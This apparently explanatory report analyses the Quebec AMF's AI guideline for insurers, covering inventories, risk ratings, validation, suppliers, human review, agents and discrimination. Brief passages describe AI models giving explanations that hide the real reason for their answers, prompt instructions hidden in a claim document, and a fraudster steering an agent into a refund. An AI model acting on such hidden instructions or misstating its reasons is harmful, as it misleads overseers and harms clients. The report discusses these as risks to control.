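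In that version, the AMF defined a model as a "formalized representation of a concept, process or system" that uses statistics, finance, economics, mathematics or other concepts to understand and predict behaviour. The definition is broad enough to include both a formula that estimates an insurer's capital needs and a neural network that estimates repair costs from photographs. But the AMF wanted institutions to concentrate on complex models and those that matter most to their operations, and did not mean its expectations to cover every model they use.

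Model risk comes from flaws or limits in how people design, build, install or use a model. The AMF said that the risk lies less in the model's results than in the conclusions and decisions that people base on them. For example, a model might estimate repair costs in Montreal accurately but still cause harm if an adjuster used it for a house in Sept-Îles, where materials cost more to deliver.

Each model gets a rating based on quantitative and qualitative criteria. The AMF's examples of quantitative criteria include the size and growth of the portfolio the model covers, its effect on capital and its potential effect on customers. The qualitative examples include how heavily the institution uses the model, how complex its statistics are and how reliable its inputs are. A higher rating generally means more work to reduce the risk.

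The model owner selects the model, coordinates its development and monitors it afterwards. The owner may also be its developer or user, but validation should be independent of development. Validation may include checking the model's rating, and whoever approves the model should confirm that rating.

The AMF also expected institutions to keep a central inventory of "all important models in use and recently decommissioned". The consultation version lists 17 items to record for each model, including its version, approved use, limitations, latest validation date, next review date and whether its output feeds into another model. The institution should decide who may change the inventory and check that it is accurate.

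### From model ratings to a system rating

A system's risk rating should take into account the rating of every model in it. Suppose a home insurer uses three models in its claims system, and rates the photograph model 2, the repair-cost model 3 and the fraud model 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The AMF does not explain how to combine these ratings, so the insurer could use the average, 3, or the highest, 4.

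Neither number reflects how the models work together. If each model is right in 95% of files and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 86% of files (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and roughly one file in seven contains at least one error. A model's rating may also miss features of the system, such as whether it can send a payment or read a client's medical records.

The two sets of ratings can lead to conflicting restrictions, in which case the AMF wants those on the system to prevail over those on the model. For instance, the insurer might forbid the cost model to run on prices more than a month old, but also forbid any change to the claims system between its six-monthly validations. The restriction on the system should prevail, so the cost model would sometimes run on older prices. The insurer might then decide to validate the system more often.

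The rule is awkward when the system's limit is looser than the model's. If the insurer allows the cost model to handle claims of up to $10,000 and the whole system claims of up to $25,000, the rule could be read literally to mean that the higher limit applies. But the insurer can respect both limits by staying within $10,000, so there is arguably no conflict, and this cautious reading seems closer to the AMF's purpose.

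Monitoring and controls for a whole system are added to those for its individual models. An insurer that checks the cost model's accuracy every month should keep doing so when it starts a quarterly review of complaints about the whole system. An adjuster's review of the system's recommendations does not replace a control on the fraud model. Keeping both levels is safer than choosing one, but it can duplicate work, which will burden a small insurer more than a large one.

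### Risk across the whole institution

The AMF expects an institution to "rigorously manage material risks" from AI so that it has a "holistic view" of them. The institution should be able to identify, assess, quantify, control, reduce and monitor the risks of each system. It should also know its overall exposure before controls (inherent risk) and after them (residual risk). It should keep an up-to-date list of the important risks and adjust how it manages them as AI and related technologies develop.

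Individual ratings alone would not show an institution's overall risk from AI. An insurer might have twelve tools that summarize documents, draft emails and search internal policies, each with a low rating. If all twelve relied on the same supplier's language model, a faulty update could disrupt them all at once. The periodic assessment of overall risk gives the institution a chance to notice this dependence, if the inventory or another record shows which systems share a supplier.

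The institution should also prefer systems that contribute significantly to its operations, decisions or risk assessment and that produce reliable and useful results. It should modify or withdraw systems that no longer suit its needs. A good inventory helps with this by showing which systems the institution has.

### Which systems belong in the inventory

Under the French text of the guideline, an institution should regularly count all its models and AI systems, but it should record in the central inventory those "dont elle juge le risque non négligeable" ("whose risk it judges not to be negligible"). Several summaries state more broadly that every AI system must be in the inventory. Décary-Kostiw and colleagues write that the AMF expects a centralized directory of "all their AI systems", the Chambre de l’assurance tells its members much the same, and BLG starts its checklist with an inventory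 of "all AIS".

The AMF expects full register entries only for AI systems whose risk is more than negligible. This is easy to miss because the guideline first says that an institution should keep a register of key information on the AI systems it uses, and mentions the threshold only in the next subsection. Recording every system is a safe way to comply, since nothing in the guideline prevents an institution from including those with negligible risk, but it is more than the AMF expects and could be a burden. If an insurer counted 60 systems and judged the risk of 40 to be negligible, it would need full entries for only 20.

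The AMF does not define "negligible", so each institution has to decide which systems count as negligible. It should also rate every system it uses, including those left out of the inventory, and it needs to keep those ratings somewhere. A simple solution is a short list of the negligible systems, with each one's use, rating and reason for being left out. The list would also help the insurer explain how it got from 60 systems to 20 if the AMF asked.

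Canada's federal regulator uses a similar threshold for models, since OSFI's *Guideline E-23* limits the inventory to those with non-negligible inherent risk.

The AMF suggests that the model inventory could serve as the central inventory of AI systems. That would avoid contradictory registers, but the entries would not match exactly. The consultation version of the model guideline refers to "important" models, and a system can pose a risk even if none of its models is important. For example, a chatbot might use a simple model to choose among approved answers and still give a client the wrong answer about flood coverage.

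### What an entry contains

An inventory entry should combine information about the system with the information already recorded about each of its models. Annex 2 of the guideline gives eight examples of information specific to AI systems, and an institution may choose others. The entries on the right, for the home insurer's claims system, are invented.

| Information in Annex 2 | Possible entry |
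|---|---|
| Use of dynamic calibration, with limits on its frequency, the mathematical models and their factors | Fraud model only, at most once a month, with no new factors |
| Origin and description of secondary data used for training or continued learning | Municipal building records, originally collected for property tax |
| A person's involvement in interpreting results | An adjuster reviews every recommended refusal |
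| Isolation from other systems, for confidentiality and cybersecurity | No access to the payment system |
| A backup if the system fails | Adjusters sort the claims by hand |
| Technological controls that can generate automated alerts | Alert if the weekly refusal rate exceeds 9% |
| Triggers for validation | A supplier's update, or a new type of property |
| The system's risk rating | High |

Most of these items help someone to act when a system goes wrong. A manager who learns that the fraud model is faulty can check whether it changes by itself, whether it can send payments and what the adjusters should do in the meantime. Annex 2 omits the number of clients a system affects, which the manager would probably also want to know. The model inventory would supply some of the details missing from Annex 2, such as the owner's name and whether the model came from a supplier.

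The AMF wants the inventory to support decisions about the systems. A register that is accurate when completed in April 2027 but never used again would therefore not be enough.

### Rating a system before all the facts are in

The factors behind a system's rating should reflect its inherent risks. The institution should include the model ratings among these factors. The AMF suggests that it could also use quantitative factors, such as estimates of the possible operational, financial or security consequences, and qualitative factors, such as how autonomous the system is and how likely it is to break a law or rule. The law firm Dentons noted that the draft had a longer list.

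An institution will often lack some of the facts it needs to rate an AI system. If an insurer buys a chatbot and the supplier has not yet explained what data it was trained on, the insurer could assign a cautious provisional rating, say 4 out of 5, for planning and assessment. Once the supplier does, the insurer should review the rating, which might fall to 2 or stay at 4.

In the French text, a provisional rating is optional but revising it is expected. BLG reverses this, writing that institutions "should" assign a provisional rating and "may" revise it. The difference is small in practice, because an institution should have a rating for every system it uses, and a provisional one is the obvious way to avoid a gap. It matters more for a pilot project, which an insurer might reasonably leave unrated until it decides whether to use the system.

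Institutions should update their ratings "regularly". The draft had called for annual reviews, according to the law firm DWW's *Quebec Financial Markets Regulator Releases Draft AI Guidelines for Comment*. The consultation version of the model guideline lists events that should prompt a review of a model's rating, such as a change in the business environment, growth in a business line, an unexpected drop in performance or a significant modification. AI systems need the same attention, especially if the supplier can update them without the institution's involvement. For example, an update might allow a chatbot that could only answer questions to change a client's policy.

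If a model's rating exceeds the institution's risk appetite, the AMF suggested modifying the model, monitoring it or reassessing its rating more often, or limiting its use.

### What the rating adjusts

The rating should determine how much work the institution does on a system. The AMF lists five things that the rating should adjust. The middle and right-hand columns are invented examples of what an insurer might decide.

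| What the rating adjusts | A tool that summarizes meetings | A system that recommends refusing claims |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and its frequency | A short test every year | Full tests before use and every six months |
| Documentation | One page | A full record of data, limits and test results |
| Level of approval, for use and for exceptions | Head of the department | The executive accountable for AI |
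| Nature, scope and frequency of monitoring | A yearly question to users | Weekly tracking of refusals and complaints |
| Schedule for reviewing the rating | Every two years | Every six months |

Rules are weaker when exceptions are easy to get. In the consultation version of the model guideline, exceptions include using a model outside its intended purpose and missing a scheduled validation. If a claims manager wanted to use a system for another month after its validation was due, the system's rating should determine who can approve that.

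An institution could also set rules by type of system, such as requiring all generative tools to log their answers. The AMF wants these rules to apply in addition to the measures that depend on the risk rating, so a high-risk chatbot that logs its answers would still need the tests its rating requires.

### A worked example

The AMF gives no formula or scale for the rating and no cut-off between low and high, so the following example is invented. An insurer scores three systems from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk) on the ratings of their models, their potential impact, their autonomy and the risk of non-compliance.

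The meeting summarizer drafts minutes of internal meetings. The claims triage system sorts home insurance claims and recommends which to refuse, but an adjuster decides. The client-service agent answers policyholders' questions and can change an address or a payment date without human approval.

| System | Model risk | Impact | Autonomy | Non-compliance | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
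| Meeting summarizer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Claims triage | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Client-service agent | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 | 5 |

Claims triage is the riskiest system by average score, at 3.25 against 3.0 for the agent, but the agent is the riskiest by highest score, at 5 against 4. The summarizer ranks last by either method. If the insurer's only validator had time to test one system before May 2027, the choice of method would determine which one.

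Averaging lets low scores offset a high one. The agent's full autonomy counts for less because its models are simple and its mistakes are usually cheap to correct. Taking the highest score assumes that one serious weakness is enough to make a system risky. This is more cautious, but it puts the agent in the same class as a system that scores 5 on everything. If the insurer called any rating of 4 or more "high", none of its three systems would be high-risk by average, but two would be by highest score.

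The insurer could also give some factors more weight. If it counted autonomy twice, claims triage would average 3.0 and the agent 3.4, so the agent would rank first. The order changes once autonomy counts for more than one and a third times as much as each of the other factors. Few boards would debate whether to use a weight of 1.2 or 1.5, but the choice could determine which system gets the stricter controls.

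An average score of 3.25 also looks more precise than it is, because the scores only put systems in order. Nothing ensures that the step from 4 to 5 on autonomy is as large as the step from 1 to 2 on impact.

The insurer also has to decide whether the adjuster counts as a control. Claims triage scores only 2 for autonomy because the adjuster decides on each refusal. If the adjuster is a control, the insurer should arguably ignore that review when it rates inherent risk. The autonomy score might then be 5, which would raise the average to 4.0 and the highest score to 5. Claims triage would have the highest average and tie with the agent on highest score. The AMF names autonomy as a possible factor but does not say whether human review lowers it. Adjusters under time pressure may accept whatever the system recommends, so an insurer would be wise to calculate the rating both with and without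 their review.

### Comparing one institution with another

BLG describes the ratings as an internal management tool over which institutions retain discretion. The AMF expects each institution to rate its own systems consistently but does not expect different institutions to reach the same result, so "high" at one insurer may correspond to "medium" at another.

Two insurers can have legitimate reasons to rate the same system differently. One might use a supplier's triage system to decide which claims to read first, and the other might use it to refuse claims. But if both use it in the same way, and their ratings differ because one averages its scores for the risk factors while the other takes the highest, the difference doesn't reflect the risk to clients. The AMF would learn more by asking for the score on each factor and the reasons for it than by counting the high-risk systems each insurer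 reports.

In the consultation version of the model guideline, the AMF expected models supplied by a parent company to be rated separately at each subsidiary. For example, a fraud model might be a minor tool for a large parent but the main defence for a small subsidiary.

### The temptation to rate low

A high rating brings more tests, more paperwork, approval from someone more senior and closer monitoring. A department that wants to launch a system soon therefore has a reason to score it low, perhaps without intending to deceive. If the insurer in the worked example treated every average above 3 as high, claims triage would be high-risk at 3.25. Taking one point off any factor would lower the average to 3.0 and exempt the system from the stricter checks.

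The highest-score rule makes the rating for claims triage harder to influence, because claims triage scores 4 for both impact and non-compliance, and lowering only one of them would change nothing. The rule protects the agent's rating less well, because the agent has only one 5 and lowering that score would lower the rating. Institutions may also be tempted to avoid giving any 5s, since a single 5 has such large consequences.

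For models, validators check the rating and an approver confirms it, which helps to counter this. The AI guideline does not specify who assigns or reviews a system's rating. An institution could ask the validators to confirm system ratings as well, and write down what each score means, for example that an impact of 4 means a client could wrongly lose more than $5,000. It could also compare the ratings with a year's complaints and faults. If low-rated systems had caused most of them, the rating method would need to change.

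### Tools that nobody declares

An inventory can include only the systems the institution knows about, so it misses shadow AI, the tools employees use without approval. Mondaq's *Navigating Canada’s emerging AI landscape* reports a poll of Canadian financial professionals in which 20% pointed to "ad-hoc or unofficial AI use by employees". The figure is only a rough indication, since respondents may not know what their colleagues do or may prefer not to say.

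The AMF describes the guideline's scope as use "by the institution", and it is debatable whether that includes an underwriter who secretly pastes a client's file into a public chatbot. An institution would be unwise to rely on that doubt, because the client's information has left the institution either way and the institution still has its duty to follow sound practices.

The AMF expects institutions to count their AI tools regularly but does not explain how to find tools missing from the official records. An institution could look at software purchases, employees' expense claims and the websites its computers connect to. It should also check programs it already owns, because a supplier may add an AI assistant to accounting software in a routine update. None of these methods would reveal a chatbot on an employee's own phone, so the institution also has to ask employees, who need to believe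 they can answer honestly.

The threshold for the inventory could encourage employees to declare the tools they use. Many would not declare a tool that tidies up emails if that meant a 25-field form and a six-week wait, but more of them probably would if it took two minutes. The institution should ask what they use the tool for, since the same program may be harmless for a lunch invitation and risky for a disability claim.

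### Should the AMF have set the method?

The AMF reported that participants in its 2024 consultation wanted principles that scale with the level of risk, which would have been hard to reconcile with a single formula for rating risk. A life insurer may worry most about medical data, and a trust company about errors in estates that take years to discover. Larger institutions already have methods for rating their models, and a separate formula for AI could give the same software two different ratings. If the cut-off were public, departments would also know exactly how low they need to score.

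OSFI took a similar view of its own rule when some respondents complained that its definition of a model was too broad. It replied in *Ligne directrice E-23, Gestion du risque de modélisation (2027)* that it had deliberately kept the definition general, and that institutions were responsible for identifying their models and managing them in proportion to their ratings.

These are good reasons not to prescribe a formula, but the AMF could still have given examples of negligible, moderate and high-risk systems. The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026) includes a "materiality ladder" for different uses of AI and calls for only light controls on low-impact productivity tools, without creating new requirements. A similar ladder for Quebec would let Desjardins keep its own method and give a mutual with 40 employees a starting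 point.

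## From choosing a system to monitoring it

An institution works on an AI system at each stage of its life cycle, and the amount of work depends on the system's risk rating. The AMF expects an institution to "establish the governance documents needed to support the expectations for each stage". These documents are policies, processes, procedures and controls. They should apply in proportion to each system's rating and leave room for new technologies, and the institution should involve the main people concerned from the beginning. An insurer buying a claims system should therefore consult its adjusters before signing the contract.

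The seven stages cover the reason for using a system, its training data, its purchase or development, validation, approval, deployment and monitoring. The claims triage system from the rating example, which recommends refusals to an adjuster, can go through all of them. Suppose the insurer rates it high-risk and plans to buy it from a software company. The product uses another developer's large language model to read each file and write a short reason for each recommendation. The figures and events in this example are fictional.

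### The reason for using it

The institution should document its need and the reasons for its choice of system. For example, an insurer's head of claims might write that adjusters take nine days on average to open a file and that the insurer wants to cut this to four. Validators can later measure whether the system met that target. A reason such as "to modernize claims" would be hard to test, because no result would count as a failure.

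The AMF wants the institution to consider how transparent and explainable the system is, and whether the necessary controls are in place, especially if the system is autonomous or opaque. The institution should also consider whether the output could be biased or discriminatory, or could infringe privacy or intellectual property. These questions might lead the insurer to choose a safer product that only sorts claims by urgency. That could be enough to reach the four-day target, and it would avoid recommending refusals, which is where most of the risk comes from.

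The record at this stage could be a two-page memo comparing the options. It is of little use if written after the purchase to justify the decision. The AMF gives institutions a second chance to catch this problem whenever they revalidate a system already in use. They should then reassess the need, consider alternatives and ask whether the system is still the best solution given its rating.

### Training data

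The institution should ensure the quality of all the data a system learns from, both in training and in use. The AMF's examples include public and private data, tables, free text, photographs, and synthetic data, which software generates to simulate a situation or fill gaps.

Secondary data, which someone collected for another purpose, need particular care. The insurer's system uses building records that a city compiled for property tax. If an owner replaced a roof in 2021 without telling the city, the records may still show a roof from 1990, and the system might wrongly attribute storm damage to the roof's age.

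The insurer's own records can also introduce errors. If adjusters wrongly refused some claims in the past, a model trained on their decisions will treat those refusals as correct. An insurer could have a second adjuster reassess a few hundred old files before using them for training. It could then record where each dataset came from, what period it covers and which errors the adjuster found.

The AMF makes no exception for data that a supplier used. An insurer can check the claims files it provides to adapt the product, but it has almost no way to check the huge body of text used to train the language model.

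### Buying or building

An institution's criteria for selecting a system should include the system's risk rating and requirements for explainability. The AMF lets the institution vary these requirements with the purpose, the system's autonomy, the applicable regulations and the possible effects on clients. The institution should also consider systems designed to meet explicit targets for explainability and cybersecurity. For claims triage, one target might be that the system cites the policy clause and the facts in the file that support each refusal it recommends.

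A supplier's demonstration is weak evidence because the supplier chooses the files. The insurer could instead ask each bidder to process the same 300 old claims, whose correct outcomes the insurer already knows, and keep the scores to document its choice.

If the insurer built the system itself, it would know more about the code and could choose the data. But it would probably still start from another company's language model, so it would have many of the same questions about that model.

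### What an insurer can learn about a supplier's model

The AMF defines foundation models as a varied category of models, generally trained with deep learning on massive amounts of data such as text and images. It has no separate expectations for them, but it suggests that validation include a study of any third-party platforms, models and data.

How much such a study reveals depends on the question:

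| Question about the language model | Where the insurer might find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which model and version does the product use? | The contract, if the supplier agrees to name them |
| What has the developer tested it for? | Reports the developer publishes, often about general abilities and dangers |
| How well does it read Quebec home insurance files? | The insurer's own tests |
| Does anyone keep clients' data or use them for training? | The contract, and an audit if the supplier allows one |
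| When will the version change or disappear? | The contract or the developer's notices |
| Which texts did it learn from? | Usually nowhere in detail |

The insurer can often get the most useful answer by using its own files to test the model, without the developer's help. It might find that a model that does well on public tests still confuses a sewer backup, which a home policy may exclude, with a burst pipe, which it may cover.

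Some developers let anyone download their models. The insurer could run such a model on its own computers and keep the same version for as long as it liked, but it would have to secure and maintain the model itself, and it usually wouldn't learn any more about the training data.

### The AMF's guideline on third parties

The AMF's *Third-Party Risk Management Guideline* (2026) also covers suppliers. It takes effect on April 1, 2027, a month before the guideline on AI, and will replace the AMF's *Outsourcing Risk Management Guideline* (2009). The change matters for AI because a software licence does not always count as outsourcing, which means handing over an activity that the institution carries out or could carry out itself. The new guideline applies to nearly every arrangement for goods or services, including software and cloud computing, and excludes only contracts with clients and employees.

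Institutions must take all the provisions into account in arrangements they enter into on or after April 1, 2027. For older contracts, the AMF considers it reasonable to make the necessary amendments at the next renewal. If the insurer signed a five-year contract for its claims system in March 2027, that could mean waiting until 2032. The AMF also says institutions should consider how critical and risky a long-term arrangement is when they update it, so the insurer would have trouble defending a five-year wait for a system rated high-risk.

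The AMF expects institutions to set a risk appetite for third parties, manage each arrangement throughout its life and keep an inventory of them. The more detailed expectations below come from the consultation draft of the AMF's *Ligne directrice sur la gestion du risque lié aux tiers* (2025), so the final text may differ.

In the draft, the AMF wanted institutions to assess the risks of an arrangement before choosing a supplier, and then to investigate the supplier. The contract should give the institution the right to assess how the supplier manages risk and to audit the supplier, either itself or through an independent auditor. The supplier should also report serious incidents and important operational changes. It is debatable whether a new version of a language model is an important operational change, so the institution would be wise to mention new versions in the contract.

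The developer of the language model is the supplier's subcontractor in this example. The AMF wanted institutions to identify subcontractors, determine how critical they are and monitor them. An institution could also reserve the right to reject or audit a subcontractor. This may be unrealistic for the largest AI developers. A software company with 50 employees can't promise the insurer an audit of the developer if the developer has never granted it one.

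The consultation closed on December 19, 2025. In its *Submission to AMF re*, the Canadian Life and Health Insurance Association (CLHIA) asked the AMF to review its expectations on subcontractors, reconsider those on systemic concentration (many institutions' dependence on a few suppliers), exclude insurance distribution arrangements and stop requiring a "centralized" register. The AMF kept distribution arrangements in the final guideline. Its summary of the final expectations mentions an inventory without calling it centralized, so the AMF may have accepted the request about the register. The AMF published comments from eight respondents, including the CLHIA, Desjardins, iA, KPMG and the federally regulated bank CIBC.

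Many AI products come with a standard-form contract that a small insurer cannot negotiate. The AMF recognized this in the draft but did not exempt such contracts. Under the draft, the institution should choose the supplier using the available information, and its monitoring should focus on its own business continuity and other measures that make it more resilient. This would help if the claims system stopped working and adjusters had to sort the files by hand, but it would help less if the system kept working and gave worse answers after an update, which is a common worry with AI. The insurer would need to rerun its 300 test files to notice the change.

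### Validation and its triggers

Validators should consider what the institution wants the system to achieve and how risky the system is. The AMF suggests that they assess whether people can explain the output, how secure the system is and whether its methods and tools are up to date, and that they also study third-party components. Their report should list the system's limits, which the insurer can pass on to adjusters. Validation can fail if, for example, validators test the March version of a product and the supplier installs a new version in June.

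The AMF also wants institutions to choose events that trigger a new validation, and these triggers should provide real control over nine risks. Two of the risks are bias and discrimination on prohibited grounds. The table shows the other seven, with possible triggers for the claims system.

| Risk | How it could arise | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, a plausible statement with no basis | The system cites an exclusion that is not in the policy | Two invented clauses in a month |
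| Dynamic calibration | The fraud model adjusts to adjusters' decisions, which often followed its own advice | A monthly adjustment that changes the refusal rate by more than one percentage point |
| Conflict of interest | The supplier earns more when the insurer pays fewer claims | A change in the supplier's fees or owner |
| Cybersecurity | A claimant hides instructions to the language model in a document | An attack on this product or a similar one |
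| Quality of secondary data | A city changes how it records renovations | A new edition of the building records |
| Intellectual property | The system copies a private engineering report into other clients' files | A new source of documents |
| Departure from the institution's stated ethics | The insurer has promised leniency after disasters, but the system recommends more refusals | An unusual refusal rate after a flood |

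The last risk makes an institution's public statements relevant to validation. The AMF notes that an institution may have expressed its ethical positions in its code of ethics or in communications to shareholders or the public. If an insurer advertises its generosity after a flood, for example, its validators can test the system against that claim.

If the language model changed every month and each change triggered a six-week full validation, the validators would never finish. The insurer could instead run its 300 test files after each update and do a full validation only if the results changed substantially.

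### Whether an explanation is true

Explainability is relevant when the institution justifies, selects, validates and deploys a system. The AMF defines it as the ability to explain a system's actions and decisions in an accessible way. But an accessible explanation can be wrong. For example, the claims system might attribute its recommendation to a client reporting a leak too late when the deciding factor was the age of the building.

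Research on language models suggests that this is a serious risk. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) examined cases in which a hint added to a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These rates may not hold for newer models.

A supplier could also cause the problem by accident if it trained a claims system to write explanations that adjusters like. The explanations could sound better while the real reasons for the recommendations stayed the same.

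Researchers can also study what happens inside a model, but they still struggle to explain fully how a large one reaches its answers. An insurer that rents a model through a software company would rarely have access to its internal activity anyway.

The insurer can still test explanations without access to the system's internal workings. It could take 100 claims that the system recommended refusing, where the explanation was late reporting, change the reporting date in each file so that the claim was on time, and run them again. If only 30 recommendations changed, late reporting was probably not decisive in most of the others, although some of those claims may have had a second good reason for refusal.

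The explanations would be more trustworthy if the language model extracted the facts from each file, such as the dates of the leak and the report, and a simple formula produced the recommendation. An adjuster could then check the facts and follow the arithmetic. The formula might miss patterns that a more complex model would detect, but this seems a reasonable trade-off for a decision to refuse a claim.

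### Approval when information is missing

An institution may want to use a system with a high risk rating that it cannot fully assess, for instance because the supplier won't disclose its training data. The AMF does not rule this out, but it expects the institution to reduce the risks and impose constraints that fit its risk appetite. It gives the example of having a person analyse the results.

Décary-Kostiw and colleagues' summary does not mention the missing information, so an institution could think that the AMF wants human review of every high-rated system.

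The insurer could also use the system only for claims under $5,000, or run it for three months without showing adjusters its recommendations and compare them with the adjusters' decisions. Or it could turn the product down. The approval record should state what the insurer does not know, which constraints it has chosen and when they expire, because a temporary exception without an expiry date can easily last for years.

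### Whether human review works

Human review works only if the reviewer notices the system's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to about 45%. Experience reduced but did not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much.

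*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Adjusters can therefore add the most when they have information the system lacks, such as what a client explained on the phone.

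These experiments did not involve insurance claims. An adjuster may have more or less time than a participant in an experiment, and clients can complain about a refusal.

The insurer can measure whether its review works. Suppose the system recommends refusing 48 claims a month and a careful audit finds that 12 of those claims are valid. Adjusters who review the files properly should overturn about 12 recommendations a month. If they overturn only one or two, the review is mostly a formality. The insurer could ask adjusters to record their own opinion before seeing the recommendation, or include a few wrong recommendations as a test and correct them before any client receives a decision. At 20 minutes per file, reviewing all 48 claims would take 16 hours a month, which even a small insurer could probably manage.

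### Deployment

At deployment, the institution should make sure the system remains sound and reliable in its operating environment. The AMF expects the institution to assess cyber risk and weaknesses in its infrastructure beforehand, and to check that it can explain the output to the people concerned. The record could include the test results, the system's access rights and the name of whoever approved its deployment.

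An attacker who takes over an AI tool can potentially do whatever the tool has permission to do. The insurer's inventory lists the claims system as having no access to the payment system, so an attacker who took over the claims system could distort recommendations or read files but could not send money directly. Testing the language model alone would not reveal these risks, because much of the danger depends on what the insurer connects the model to.

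### Monitoring and model drift

Monitoring should ensure that a system still suits its purpose. The AMF expects institutions to monitor how a system performs, how people use it, and the risks to compliance and reputation. For example, adjusters might start using the home claims system for claims from small shops, and a monitor that tracks only accuracy on home claims would miss that. Institutions should also set monitoring standards for each level of risk, with guidance for systems that are autonomous or use dynamic calibration.

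A system can get worse even if nobody changes it. The AMF defines model drift as the degradation of a model caused by a change in its input or output data. Suppose the claims system wrongly flags 1% of valid claims for leaking pipes but 10% of valid claims for storm damage, because its training data contained few storms. A year after deployment, storms have become more common, so the system wrongly flags a larger share of valid claims overall.

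| Claims per month | At deployment | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Valid pipe claims | 700, of which it flags 7 | 500, of which it flags 5 |
| Valid storm claims | 50, of which it flags 5 | 250, of which it flags 25 |
| Invalid claims | 50, of which it flags 36 | 50, of which it flags 36 |
| Recommended refusals | 48 of 800 (6%) | 66 of 800 (8.25%) |
| Recommended refusals of valid claims | 12 | 30 |

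The number of valid claims that the system recommends refusing has more than doubled, although its error rate for each kind of claim has not changed. The overall refusal rate is still below the insurer's 9% alert threshold. The alert might go off in some weeks by chance, and a busy manager could dismiss it. If the insurer tracked pipe and storm claims separately and audited a sample of each, it would find the cause much sooner.

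Dynamic calibration could correct the drift or make it worse. The fraud model could learn from the results of careful audits that most storm claims are valid, but recalibrating it on the decisions of adjusters who had accepted its wrong recommendations would reinforce those mistakes.

### Agents that take many steps

The claims system leaves the decision to an adjuster, but the client-service agent in the rating example acts without approval. Agents fit the definition of an AI system. The AMF mentions autonomy when discussing risk ratings, explainability, controls and monitoring, but it has no rules specifically for agents.

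Some of the expectations fit agents well. An institution should ask why it needs an agent, limit its access and monitor it more closely than a system that only gives advice. The AMF's example of human review, in which a person analyses the result a system produces, fits less well because an agent may already have acted, for example by sending a cheque, before anyone analyses its results.

Errors accumulate over an agent's steps, as they do across the models in a claims system. If an agent is 99% accurate at each step and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake about 82% of the time. A validator who tested only single steps would therefore overestimate how often the agent completes the whole task correctly.

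A sequence of steps can also be risky even when each step looks harmless. Suppose a fraudster persuades the agent to change a client's address, cancel the client's email notices and then reissue a refund cheque. An employee who reviews each request separately might approve all three. A control on the whole sequence could require a phone call to the client before any payment within 30 days of a change of address.

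An institution could add four rules of its own for agents. A person should approve actions that are hard to reverse, the agent should have only the access its task requires, software should log each action, and a named employee should be able to stop the agent at any time. These rules follow fairly directly from the AMF's expectations about controls and autonomy, but a small insurer might not think of them. The AMF could add them as examples without writing a new guideline.

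### Withdrawing a system

The AMF expects institutions to withdraw AI systems that no longer suit their needs, but it does not list withdrawal among the seven stages or describe how to carry it out.

If the insurer switched the system off, it would have to decide what happens to open claims, who sorts new ones and how long to keep the system's records. A client might dispute a refusal two years later, and the insurer would then need to know which version had made the recommendation and why the adjuster accepted it.

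The supplier may also force a withdrawal by discontinuing a product or the language model it relies on. In the draft of the third-party guideline, the AMF wanted institutions to develop and test exit strategies for planned and unexpected endings. The contract should provide for a transition period and the return of data in a usable format. For the claims system, the test could be a week in which adjusters sort every file by hand. If the insurer has gone from ten adjusters to four since it bought the system, it may find that its backup plan no longer works.

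## Preventing discrimination

An AI system can treat clients worse because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or disability, even if nobody intended it to. In section 8.2 of the guideline, the AMF expects an institution to list the variables that would be discriminatory for each system to use. The institution should promptly correct any system that uses them and report on the problem. If a system leads to decisions that affect clients, the institution should also document the groups for which it monitors and corrects bias. The AMF doesn't provide a list of forbidden variables or a test for bias, so institutions have to work out both from human rights law and their own data.

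### What goes on the list

The list should cover both factors, such as a client's religion, and proxy variables, such as regular donations to a particular parish. The AMF defines a proxy variable as one that replaces a variable that cannot be measured directly. A proxy for religion or ethnic origin usually enters a model by accident, when the software selects it because it improves the predictions.

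Whether a variable belongs on the list depends on what the system is for. A life insurer may consider a client's sex when it sets a premium, while a lender in the same financial group may not consider it when deciding on a loan. A list for a home insurer's claims triage system might begin like this:

| Variable | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| Client's name | It can suggest ethnic origin, sex or religion |
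| Language of the claim | Language is itself a prohibited ground of discrimination |
| Source of income | It can show that a client receives social assistance |
| Postal zone | It can stand in for ethnic origin, but it also helps to predict flooding |

The postal zone is the hardest factor to decide on. The insurer might let the system use the zone to check whether a river has flooded nearby, but not to assess whether a client is honest.

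The AMF expects a list for "each" system an institution uses, but it introduces this part of the guideline as concerning systems that may affect clients, so a list seems unnecessary for a tool that summarizes internal meetings. An institution would still be wise to write one for a tool that screens job applicants, because human rights law prohibits discrimination in hiring and discrimination is also one of the risks that should trigger validation.

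Institutions should give the lists to the people concerned in good time. For a purchased system, this is ideally before the supplier adapts the product. Décary-Kostiw and colleagues summarize the expectation as identifying the variables a system uses that may lead to discriminatory results. Their summary describes a review of an existing system, but an institution can write the AMF's list of forbidden variables before it has a system.

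Bias and discrimination need separate checks. The AMF defines bias as a systematic error that favours a subset of data or a group of the population. A model that overestimates the cost of repairing brick houses is biased, but probably not discriminatory. A model that correctly predicts more defaults in one ethnic group is not biased under this definition, but a lender that refused loans to members of the group for that reason could still be discriminating.

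### The prohibited grounds

The prohibition itself comes from Quebec's human rights charter, the Assemblée nationale du Québec's *Charte des droits et libertés de la personne* (1975). Section 10 contains these grounds:

- race, colour, and ethnic or national origin
- sex, gender identity or expression, pregnancy and sexual orientation
- civil status, and age except as provided by law
- religion, political convictions and language
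- social condition
- a handicap, or the use of any means to palliate it

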